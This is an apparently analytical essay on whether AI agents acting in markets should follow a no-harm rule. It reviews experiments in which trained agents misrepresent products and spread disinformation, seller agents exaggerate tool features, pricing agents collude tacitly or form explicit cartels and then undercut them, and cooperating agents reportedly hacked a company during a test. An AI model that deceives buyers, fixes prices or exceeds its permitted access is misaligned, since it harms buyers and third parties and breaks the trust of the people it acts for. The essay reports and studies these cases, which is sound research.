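| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
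| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

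The link between success and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales raised Llama's misrepresentation rate only from 2.28% to 2.41%, which is within the range of 1.76% to 2.54% found in three checks of the untrained model. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose.

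The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the persuasive effect isn't confined to simulated customers. But buyers who could check the facts might punish a seller for inventing them.

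### Sellers that nobody told to lie

More capable models may exaggerate even when they haven't been trained to win. Tang, Bai and colleagues (*Toolflation*, 2026) built markets from real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, with ten tools competing on each platform. Seller agents wrote short descriptions of the tools, and buyer agents read them and picked a tool to answer each of 360 questions. Tang and colleagues had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which questions each could answer.

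Each seller agent saw an example of its own tool's output, every tool's current description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. It was instructed only to get selected more often, with no mention of honesty. It could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. All the sellers in a market ran on the same model, and Tang and colleagues tried five models.

In all 20 markets, the descriptions came to list more features than the originals, including some the tools usually failed to provide. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. The best tool's share of the choices fell from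 about 63% to 11%.

This is good evidence that competition alone can lead some current agents to mislead people they never deal with directly. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since all five had the same incentives. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the sellers exaggerated only mildly. But a seller's instructions come from its vendor, who may prefer to leave that sentence out.

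### Selection without any intention to compete

An agent can compete without knowing it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and asked them to do long multiplications. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market they paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

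At first, the agents wrote about 309 tokens per question, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Over 25 rounds, the average answer shrank to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had penalised accuracy, but agents that showed their working were both more accurate and more expensive. In a second market, which didn't charge for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94%.

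The agents had no memory and knew nothing about payments, so they can't have been scheming. If following the no-harm rule costs money, the same process could remove agents that follow it, even if every developer and agent means well. But the result depends heavily on what the market pays for, and a market that pays for wrong answers is unusually bad.

### Selfish strategies in large groups

Willis and colleagues studied what happens when users copy one another's choice of agent. They asked three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or collectively minded. The models turned the strategies into code, so the games could run with hundreds of players over 20 rounds.

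In the simplest game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it. Contributions double, and everyone shares the result equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. In a group of 4, a player who stops contributing gains 0.5, and each of the others loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gains about 0.97, and each of the others loses only about 0.03. A no-harm rule that ignored very small harms would let everyone in the large group stop contributing, and each would then get 1 instead of 2.

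In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction, compared their payoffs with those of other users, and tended to copy the ones who did better. After 2,000 generations, the results were as follows, where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest:

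| | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Collective instruction, groups of 4 | Collective instruction, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared contributions | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, selfish agents took over and nearly everyone did badly. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to contain only cooperative agents, which earned so much that other users copied them. Cooperative instructions weren't always enough, though. When 64 Gemini agents shared the resource and all had the collective instruction, they achieved only about half of the best possible total.

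These agents were anonymous and couldn't talk, punish one another or build a reputation, which are the usual ways people sustain cooperation. The simulated users also cared only about payoffs. For these reasons, Willis and colleagues present their results as a warning about risks, not a prediction. They didn't test the no-harm rule itself, but an agent that follows the rule would face the same problem as the collectively minded agents if others could earn more by ignoring it.

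### Can an agent afford to keep the rule?

Under the strict version of the rule, which takes the status quo as the baseline, the agent cannot defend itself in a price war. If its rival cuts the price to 8 first, the agent sells nothing at 10. It could match the price and earn 150, but that would reduce the rival's profit from 300 to 150. The rule therefore forbids it, and the agent's principal would go out of business without having protected anybody.

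An agent that follows Heath's version, or counts only losses of entitlements, can match the price. It gives up only the sales it could have won by cheating, and their number depends mostly on whether buyers can check sellers' claims. In *Toolflation*, buyers saw only the tools' descriptions. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could publish what each tool returned, which would let an honest seller of a good tool prove its claims. Lying may also help less than agents expect. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents bid against one another for contracts, GPT-5 made more false claims when explicitly permitted to deceive, but it did not win more often.

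*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) likewise focuses on the incentives that a marketplace operator controls, because agents tend to become less honest when honesty costs them money. An operator can, for example, require sellers to back their claims with a warrant. In the simulations of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), warrants and reputation scores together almost eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or debts. During a price war, however, deception returned to about the level found with reputation scores alone. This weakness is a problem because price competition drives a market towards efficiency.

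None of the market experiments tested an agent that reliably kept the rule against competitors that broke it, so it is uncertain how much business such an agent would lose. But if a law or a marketplace holds every seller to the same standard of honesty, no seller loses customers to a rival by meeting it. Sellers could also agree on such a standard among themselves, but agents that can make and enforce that agreement could use the same means to keep the price at 10.

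## Gains for a group at the expense of outsiders

Suppose the two sellers reach such an agreement and raise the price from 10 to 12. A unit still costs them 5, each still has 50 buyers, and every buyer is willing to pay at least 12.

| | Both charge 10 | Both charge 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller earns | 250 | 350 | +100 |
| Second seller earns | 250 | 350 | +100 |
| Buyers pay in total | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 for the buyers |

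For the sellers, this is a Pareto improvement. It isn't one if the buyers count too, because each of them pays 2 more. An agent that considered only the negotiating parties would therefore recommend a cartel, in which competitors act together to share the profits a monopolist would make.

Here the price rise only moves money from buyers to sellers, but usually some buyers also stop buying. If 10 of each seller's buyers would pay no more than 11, each seller earns 40 × 7 = 280, which is 30 more than before. The 80 remaining buyers lose 2 each, and the 20 who drop out each lose the 1 they gained from buying at 10. The sellers gain 60 in total and the buyers lose 180, a net loss of 120.

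Even if the buyers are counted, whether the joint price rise harms them depends on the baseline. Using the status quo as the baseline rules out the rise, but it also ruled out the price cut in the same market. Using the security level permits the rise, because a buyer can guarantee only the option of buying nothing. Using the sellers' absence also permits it, because without them there would be no product to buy. Entitlements are a more promising baseline, but buyers have no right to a price of 10, and either seller may raise its own price. The joint rise therefore violates the buyers' entitlements only if they have a right to sellers who set prices independently.

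### A game of three players

Deshmukh and Srinivasa's paper on responsible agents includes a game in which two players can gain at the expense of a third. Each player chooses H or T, and the payoffs depend only on how many choose T.

| | Each H player gets | Each T player gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose H | 6 | – | 18 | 216 |
| One chooses T | 6 | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Two choose T | 2 | 10 | 22 | 200 |
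| All choose T | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three players choose H, each gets 6. Any two can collude by switching to T together, which gives them 10 each and leaves the third with 2. Collusion raises the total from 18 to 22, so Deshmukh and Srinivasa instead judge the outcomes by the Nash product, the three payoffs multiplied together. This is 216 when everyone chooses H and 200 under collusion. The margin is so thin that if the excluded player got 2.2 instead of 2, collusion would have the higher product, at 220.

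Deshmukh and Srinivasa are wrong to call H the dominant strategy, which would mean that a player does better with H whatever the others do. In their own table, when exactly one other player chooses T, a player gets 10 from T and only 6 from H. They also describe everyone choosing H as the Nash equilibrium, but the collusion is an equilibrium too, because a colluder who went back to H alone would drop from 10 to 6, and the excluded player would drop from 2 to 0 by choosing T.

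If the baseline is the status quo, the no-harm rule blocks the collusion, because the third player would lose 4. But if two players have already colluded, the rule also blocks the return to H, because each colluder would lose 4.

The security level gave sensible results in the Prisoner's Dilemma but does worse here. A player can guarantee itself 2 by choosing H, and the excluded player gets exactly 2, so the rule permits the collusion. It even requires collusion when one player has chosen T, another has chosen H, and an agent has yet to choose. If the agent chooses H, the lone T player gets 1, which is below its security level, so the rule permits only T.

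The elastic sense of self doesn't reliably help either. Deshmukh and Srinivasa let a player count the total payoff of all three players as partly its own. If the other two choose at random, H scores higher under their formula once the total has more than 1/9 of the weight of the player's own payoff. But colluders don't choose at random. If an agent's partner chooses T and the third player chooses H, the agent gets 10 by choosing T and 6 by choosing H, and the total is 22 with T and 13 with H. Since T gives both a higher payoff and a higher total, the agent stays in the collusion however much weight it gives the total.

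### Alliances in zero-sum games

A third player can make cooperation possible between the other two even when the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose firms A, B and C compete for a fixed number of customers. If A stops chasing B's customers and goes after C's, A loses 1, B gains 3 and C loses 2. B can do the same for A. If both do it, they gain 2 each and C loses 4. A and B therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and all their joint gain comes from C.

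Hughes and colleagues (2020) studied problems of this kind in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Agents that learned separately by trial and error failed to form alliances, for the same reason that such agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They learned to form alliances when they could make binding contracts with one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give agents tools for cooperation, because the kind of contract that raises two players' payoffs from 1 to 6 also lets two players take from a third, and the payoffs of the two who sign it look much the same in both cases.

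Cooperating agents can also harm parties who are not players in the game. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that cooperating OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Most experiments on agents that gain together at outsiders' expense concern prices, and in most of them the agents can't make contracts or even talk. They can still collude tacitly, with each keeping its price high because of how it expects the others to respond.

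In the best-known early experiment, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. The programs used Q-learning, which builds a table of how well each action works in each situation. They settled above the competitive price (the price at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own). When one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and then both prices went back up.

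Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily, so it wasn't clear that real firms would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with GPT-4, which needs no extra training. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

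Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first included repeated instructions to do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, and with the first, profits were close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. When they went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more, so prices were high at least partly because the agents were trying to avoid such wars. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

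An owner who wrote the first set of instructions would not have known that they would produce a near-monopoly. Owners who adjust instructions to raise profits may reach that outcome more reliably. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), instructions tuned for profit made tacit collusion more stable, and the collusion persisted in markets with different demand. Agents can also avoid competition without raising prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several goods divided the market between them.

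But two identical agents are an easy case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
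| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This suggests that collusion should be rare in markets with many different sellers, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found plenty of it in markets with four sellers. He tested 11 combinations of inexpensive models from four companies, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. He scored each market from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits. Markets with four Claude agents reached 79%, those with four Gemini agents 72%, and those with four DeepSeek agents only 24%.

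Four GPT agents acting as sellers failed to collude, but their prices still drifted above the monopoly level. This harmed buyers, and the sellers lost too many customers to profit from the higher prices, so the outcome was not a Pareto improvement even among the sellers.

Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices in Lee's markets. Mixed markets with Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets would suggest, and those with Claude less so. Only the combination of all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The conflict with Keppo and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, since they varied the agents' aims and data, while Lee kept those the same for every agent and varied the model.

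Lee also cites some evidence from outside the laboratory. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its customers better.

### Whether anyone enforces the high price

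High prices alone don't prove collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel needs enforcement, because otherwise each member gains by undercutting the rest. They tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing the rival's next moves with those in the original. Some response is normal, since even a seller that cares only about its current profit lowers its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut.

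When a competitor undercut a Q-learner of the kind Calvano studied, the Q-learner cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the competitor lost money. Only one of nine language-model pricing agents that had instructions but no special training punished undercutting. Several of the others seem to have set high prices because they misread the market. For example, some moved closer to or further from the monopoly price when Tran and Yu changed only the currency unit.

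Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but did not learn to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned in some runs to match the cuts. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs earned the same profits, although only the second version would have punished a price cut.

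Keppo and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever causes them. This is right for the no-harm rule, since a buyer who pays 12 instead of 10 loses 2 either way. But the remedy depends on the cause. If agents are enforcing a high price, a regulator has to stop them from punishing anyone who cuts it. If the agents have misread the market, a new competitor or better instructions might be enough.

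The evidence conflicts on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini was sensitive to such an instruction. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the instructions didn't reduce it, but external enforcement did.

### Agents that can make a deal

Agents that can talk can tell each other their intentions instead of inferring them from prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, models operate competing vending machines at the same location. According to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)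 reports that Opus 4.8 also joined cartels, though less than earlier models.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises, the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

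These are simulations with few runs, so they can't show how often agents would collude in real shops, but they do show that some current models will propose an explicit cartel when their task is to make money. If the no-harm rule takes the agreement as its baseline, it forbids the betrayal, because selling at $2.14 harms the other members, and so the rule would hold a cartel together. But the members had no right to a cartel's profits. The offer was wrong because it was made in bad faith, or because it was made at all.

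### Who should count

The person on the other side of a deal can usually refuse it, but third parties affected by the deal cannot, because they take no part in it. A no-harm rule that covers only the parties to a deal therefore mostly protects people who could already protect themselves by refusing, and leaves out the third parties, who need protection more.

It is hard to decide how many people the no-harm rule should protect. Adding someone can lead the rule to forbid more actions, but never fewer. If we instead judged actions by the sum of people's payoffs, an extra person could count for or against an action. If the no-harm rule protected everyone and measured losses from the status quo, it would forbid almost any purchase, because of losses through price changes alone. The rule therefore depends more on a baseline that ignores some losses as it covers more people.

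A Pareto standard that ignores small losses favours cartels. If a group of sellers adds 2p to the price of something that 10 million people buy, each buyer loses almost nothing and the sellers collect £200,000. An agent that ignored losses below £1 would treat each such increase as harmless, however many it made.

Future people are hard to count as losers, because large decisions affect who meets whom, and so who is born. Suppose an agent manages a fishery for the greatest profit now and leaves it empty. This seems to harm people who will be alive in 50 years, but those who would never have existed under a more careful policy aren't worse off than they would otherwise have been, at least if their lives are worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is especially serious for a Pareto standard, which can only compare outcomes for people who exist in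 both. We could still give future people a baseline that doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise, such as a right to a working fishery, but somebody would have to decide what such rights include.

Other AI systems are easier to handle if they have no welfare of their own, because they then count only through their principals. Adding such a system to the list of affected parties does no harm as long as its payoff matches its principal's, since this only repeats a constraint. If payoffs were summed instead, a person with ten agents would be counted ten extra times. But if the system has its own target, such as the number of advertisements it delivers, listing it rules out any change that makes it do worse on that target. A spam filter would then not count as a Pareto improvement, because it harms the program that sends the spam.

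### What the law requires

Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, has long dealt with the interests of outsiders. Lawyers use "third party" more narrowly than we have, for the person an agent deals with on its principal's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists have mostly considered only the agent and its user. They describe three protections for the person on the other side:

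- **Disclosure.** If an agent says whom it represents and has authority to make the deal, the contract binds the principal. If it hides the principal's existence, the other side can hold the agent itself to the contract.
- **Apparent authority.** If a principal gives an agent a title or papers that suggest it may sign a large order, the other side can rely on them, even if the principal had privately forbidden the order.
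- **Warranty of authority.** If an agent goes beyond its authority and the other side loses money as a result, the other side can sue the agent.

None of this applies straightforwardly to software, because a program has no money to pay damages and isn't deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. An injured seller has to seek compensation from the user, the company that deployed the program or its developer. Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to solve much of the problem in online shopping, because a seller can check that a bank stands behind the purchase. They are less confident about interactions that happen before payment. For example, bots that book restaurant tables and resell them can leave the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge.

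These rules also do little for people who never deal with the agent. An agent owes loyalty to its principal within the limits of the law, but has no general duty to protect other people's prospects. A diner who can't get a table because bots have booked them all has no contract with anyone. Such people have to rely on other laws, including those on negligence, pollution and competition.

Competition law protects the buyers in the cartel example, since it generally forbids competitors to agree on prices. Its effect on tacit collusion is less clear. Tran and Yu note that the law targets agreements between people, and two programs can arrive at high prices without any such agreement. Enforcers can sometimes target the conditions that make collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. That case targeted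 the sharing of information. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in the same department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Tracing the harm to one agent

Suppose instead that the two sellers raise their prices from 10 to 12 one after the other. When the first raises its price, its buyers can all switch to the second, so nobody has to pay more. When the second follows, 100 buyers lose 2 each. If we judge each increase as it happens, the first seller did no harm and the second caused the entire loss of 200. But if either seller had stayed at 10, the buyers would have lost nothing. By that test, each seller is responsible for the full 200, so the harm attributed to them totals 400, twice the actual loss.

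In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded, while DeepSeek earned the most. The others priced a few cents below Gemini and took more of the customers, and Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. A court that punished the user whose model did the most to raise prices would target Gemini's, but a court that recovered the profits would collect the most from DeepSeek's.

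Tomašev and colleagues point out that when many people and organisations control the agents in a real market, perhaps none of them can see the whole system. They suggest limiting the damage in advance by having agents trade in partly separate markets, possibly with their own currency, so that a crisis there is less likely to spread to everyone else. The separation can't be complete, because a market with no connection to the human economy would be useless.

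Tran and Yu's method of copying a market and changing one price would be a good way to assign responsibility, since it shows directly how each agent's behaviour depends on the others'. But Tran and Yu had every agent's notes and history and could rerun the models. Someone investigating a real price rise would need the same records from each seller and access to the model versions in use at the time.

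## Other standards: weighing others' interests, compensation and agreement

Whether the no-harm rule permits a cartel or a price cut depends almost entirely on the baseline, which is a reason to look for a standard that doesn't need one. An agent could give some weight to other people's payoffs, compensate the people it harms, or do what everyone affected would agree to. Each of these standards has serious defenders, but each fails in different cases from the no-harm rule.

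### Weighing other people's payoffs

The elastic sense of self has come up several times as a single weight on somebody else's payoff. The full version, which Deshmukh and Srinivasa call computational transcendence, gives each agent an identity set $I$. This contains the agent itself and whatever else it identifies with, such as other agents, a group, or a cause that can do well or badly. Each member $o$ of the set is at some "semantic distance" $d(o)$ from the agent, which is 0 for the agent itself. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how quickly concern fades with distance. If $\pi(o)$ is the payoff of $o$, the agent maximises

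$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{o \in I} \gamma^{\,d(o)}\,\pi(o), \qquad Z = \sum_{o \in I} \gamma^{\,d(o)}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$, someone at distance 1 counts half as much as the agent, and someone at distance 3 counts an eighth as much. Deshmukh and Srinivasa compare this to a parent who is pleased when other children in the community do well but much more pleased when their own do.

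The formula has no baseline and includes the size of gains and losses, so an agent will accept a small loss to spare somebody a large one. Unlike a pure altruist, an elastic agent still counts its own payoff. Srinivasa and Deshmukh point out that an altruist in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be happy to cooperate with a defector, because that gives the other player 10. They add that a surgeon who gives up sleep to see more patients puts those patients at risk. However, the formula requires everybody's payoffs to be on a common scale, which Pareto comparisons do not.

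### How much concern cooperation takes

The threshold of 1/3 that Srinivasa and Deshmukh calculated for the Prisoner's Dilemma holds only if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent knows what the other will do, the threshold changes. Write $w$ for the weight on the other player's payoff relative to the agent's own, and leave out the division by $Z$, which doesn't affect the choice:

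- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $6 + 6w$ and defecting is worth 10, so the agent cooperates if $w$ is above 2/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating is worth $10w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$, so the agent cooperates if $w$ is above 1/9.

If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, the threshold is

$$w > \frac{1 + 3q}{9 - 3q}$$

This rises with $q$, so the more an agent trusts the other player to cooperate, the more it has to care about that player before it will cooperate itself. An agent with a weight of 1/2 cooperates with a known defector and defects against a known cooperator. That is the reverse of what the no-harm rule recommends with the security level as the baseline, and of what most people would consider decent. It happens because a cooperator is already doing well. Defecting against a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers the cooperator's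 by only 6, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 9.

When the weight is above 2/3, the agent cooperates whether or not the other player does. Against a defector it receives nothing, but at full weight its utility is 5 because it counts half of the other player's payoff of 10. Deshmukh and Srinivasa describe such an agent as feeling gratified by the other's success at its own expense.

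### A network of agents that identify with each other

They tested the idea in their message-forwarding network, where the sender gains or loses 10 and the intermediary loses a base amount of 1 by forwarding. In the simulation, 100 agents sent 200 messages, or packets, each round. An intermediary's only reward for forwarding was its share of the sender's gain.

An intermediary chose between its options at random, with odds that favoured the one with the higher utility. When no agent cared about any other, the agents dropped more packets than they forwarded. As $\gamma$ increased, the share they forwarded rose quickly to nearly 100%.

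Much of this follows from the payoffs. Forwarding leaves the sender 20 better off and the intermediary 1 worse off, so forwarding is the better choice if the intermediary gives the sender's interests a weight above 1/20. At the base cost, the formula gives a 27% chance of forwarding with no concern for the sender, 50% with a weight of 0.05 and 98% with a weight of 0.3. The simulation shows that a little concern makes help much more likely when the helper loses little and the recipient gains a lot. It is less informative about cases where the helper loses nearly as much as the recipient gains.

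In a second version, agents also adjusted their own $\gamma$ by comparing what they had received from others with what they had given. Agents that started with a low $\gamma$ settled at an average of about 0.6, and nearly all packets got through. Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude that a designer doesn't have to choose the right level in advance. But the increase is not surprising, because the update rule printed in the paper always adds a positive amount to $\gamma$. Even an agent that gives far more than it gets raises its $\gamma$, though more slowly.

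The comparison with reciprocity is also less impressive than it looks, because the reciprocal agents' result depended on where they started. Each agent began with a random chance of forwarding, watched its neighbours, and moved towards their rate. These agents ended up dropping about half of all packets, while agents with a high $\gamma$ dropped almost none. Agents that copy each other from random starting points tend to stay near their starting average, which was one half. If they had all begun by forwarding every packet, they would have continued to do so.

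### Agents that don't care back

Srinivasa and Deshmukh had left open whether a few selfish agents could invade a population of elastic ones. In the later paper, Deshmukh and Srinivasa made 20% of the agents selfish and put them at the best-connected points in the network. The network still forwarded most packets. The other agents' only defence was to increase their semantic distance from the selfish ones.

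Caring about other agents gave little protection against exploitation. The selfish agents had lower costs and higher real payoffs than the others, because their packets still got through and they never forwarded anybody else's. The caring agents did better only if we count the utility they got from other agents' success. Deshmukh and Srinivasa admit that nothing in the model deters exploitation, except that everyone's payoffs fall as selfish agents become more common. They consider it an advantage that the caring agents don't become disillusioned. This is worrying when an agent represents somebody, because its principal bears the real costs and doesn't share the utility the agent gets from others' success.

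Averaged over many combinations of $\gamma$ and the share of selfish agents, the network forwarded about 79% of packets, or 84% when agents could also adjust $\gamma$. The system is therefore fairly robust overall, but it doesn't protect the people whose agents keep it running.

### When caring leads to the worst outcome

Srinivasa and Deshmukh objected to Pareto optimality because it can accept an outcome in which one player has a negative payoff. Their own standard can do worse. In the example with five outcomes, S gives A 14 and B −1, while R gives them 8 and 4, and Q gives them 5 each. A prefers S at any weight up to 1. B's preference depends on how much B cares about A:

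- With a weight below 1/3, B prefers Q.
- Between 1/3 and 5/6, B prefers R.
- Above 5/6, B prefers S.

When each player gives the other's payoff full weight, both maximise the total, which is highest at S. Two fully elastic agents would therefore choose S together, whereas Pareto optimality only permits it. The no-harm rule forbids moving to S from the point where each player has 1.

Weighing others' interests gives mixed results in competition. The price cut from 10 to 8 earned the agent's principal 50, cost the rival 250 and saved buyers 200. If the agent gives everyone else the same weight $w$, the change in its utility is proportional to $50 - 50w$, so it cuts the price at any weight below 1. That seems right, and the no-harm rule with a status quo baseline wrongly forbids the cut. But if the agent identifies only with the rival, because it has dealt with the rival for years and never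 meets the buyers, it refuses to cut the price at any weight above 1/5. Two sellers that identify with each other but not with their customers can therefore care enough about each other to act as a cartel. Choosing the identity set again raises the question of whose interests count, and an agent that adjusts its distances by experience will tend to leave out the people it has no dealings with.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

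The dispute about the Corn Laws left economists with a choice between saying nothing about most policies and comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that avoided both, and John Hicks developed a closely related one. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Most cost-benefit analysis rests on this idea, since a project whose benefits exceed its costs in money produces enough to compensate the losers.

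The price cut narrowly fails the test, because the gains and losses are both 250. If the lower price also attracts the 20 extra buyers, the gains rise to 330 and the cut passes. A cartel that drives buyers away fails, because the sellers gain less than the buyers lose. These results are sensible, and we can reach them without Heath's theory of markets or a list of entitlements.

However, it is unclear why a possible payment should matter to somebody who won't receive it. If the gainers do pay, the change and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, so no new criterion is needed, and if they don't, the loser is still worse off. Hicks answered that a society which consistently chose such changes would probably leave nearly everyone better off in the long run, because people who lose from one change gain from others. This is the best argument for the test, and it may well hold for a government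 making thousands of unrelated decisions, but it is less plausible if the same people keep losing. Compensating poor people for a harm usually takes less money than compensating rich people for the same harm, so an agent that uses the test to route noisy lorries will keep choosing poor streets.

Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem in 1941: the test can recommend a change and then recommend changing back. Suppose an agent orders fruit for Alice and Bob, who have the same tastes as before (an apple is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a banana the reverse). There are two possible orders, which the household customarily divides like this:

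| Order | Alice gets | Bob gets | Worth to Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 bananas | 1 apple | 3 apples, 2 bananas | 2, 7 |
| 2 apples, 4 bananas | 2 apples, 3 bananas | 1 banana | 7, 2 |

Switching from the first order to the second helps Alice and hurts Bob. The switch passes the test because Alice could give Bob her three bananas, which would leave her with 4 and him with 8, and both would be better off than under the first order. Switching back then helps Bob and hurts Alice. It also passes, because Bob could give Alice his three apples, which would leave her with 8 and him with 4, and both would be better off than under the second order. So the agent has a reason to change the order every week.

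Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal doesn't. This prevents the agent from going back and forth between two options, but the agent may still cycle among three or more. Actually paying the compensation prevents both, because if every step leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, the agent can never return to where it began.

### Could agents make payment routine?

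The usual reason for not compensating people is that it costs too much to find them, agree on a sum and pay it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that without such costs, the people involved would bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever had the legal rights at the start. Suppose a lorry driver saves £3 by cutting through a quiet street, and the residents value the quiet at £5. If the residents have the right to quiet, the driver won't pay enough to be let through. If the driver has the right to use the street, the residents can pay him £4 to stay away. The driver stays away in both cases, but the residents are £4 worse off in the second.

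Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could make this kind of bargain easy enough for everyday use. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street. A lorry's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour, then either pays the fee or takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other residents' agents drop the price to zero, or even pay her to go through.

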